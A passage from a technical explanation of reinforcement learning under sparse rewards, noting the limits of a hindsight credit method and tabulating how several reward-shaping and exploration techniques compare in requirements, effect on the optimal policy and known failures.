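The formula doesn't compare an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, so it may favour routine actions to which the model would assign a high probability anyway. The more important limitation here is that the formula multiplies the credit by the return. If every attempt fails and earns 0, every action receives 0. Tan and colleagues' method therefore makes better use of successes but, unlike the relabelling method, can't create them.

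### The alternatives compared

| Method | What the designer needs | Effect on the best policy | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading advice | Advice and a fading speed | None after the advice ends | Advice ends before the first success |
| Separate helper | A shaped reward and a handover schedule | None for the main agent's reward | Main agent keeps the helper's habits |
| Tiered reward | A ranking of all states | Tiers define a new one | Agent refuses necessary steps back |
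| Curriculum or easier starts | Related tasks or control over the start | None if training ends on the full task | Easy tasks teach the wrong skill |
| Hints | Partial solutions | None on problems without hints | Success depends on the hint |
| Novelty bonus | A measure of unfamiliarity | Can change it while the bonus lasts | Endless novelty distracts the agent |
| Go-Explore | A way to group states and return to them | None if final training uses the task reward | Poor grouping fills the archive |
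| Hindsight relabelling | A success test for many goals | None if outcomes are deterministic | Lucky outcomes look like skill |
| Hindsight credit | Some successful attempts | No general guarantee | No signal when every attempt fails |
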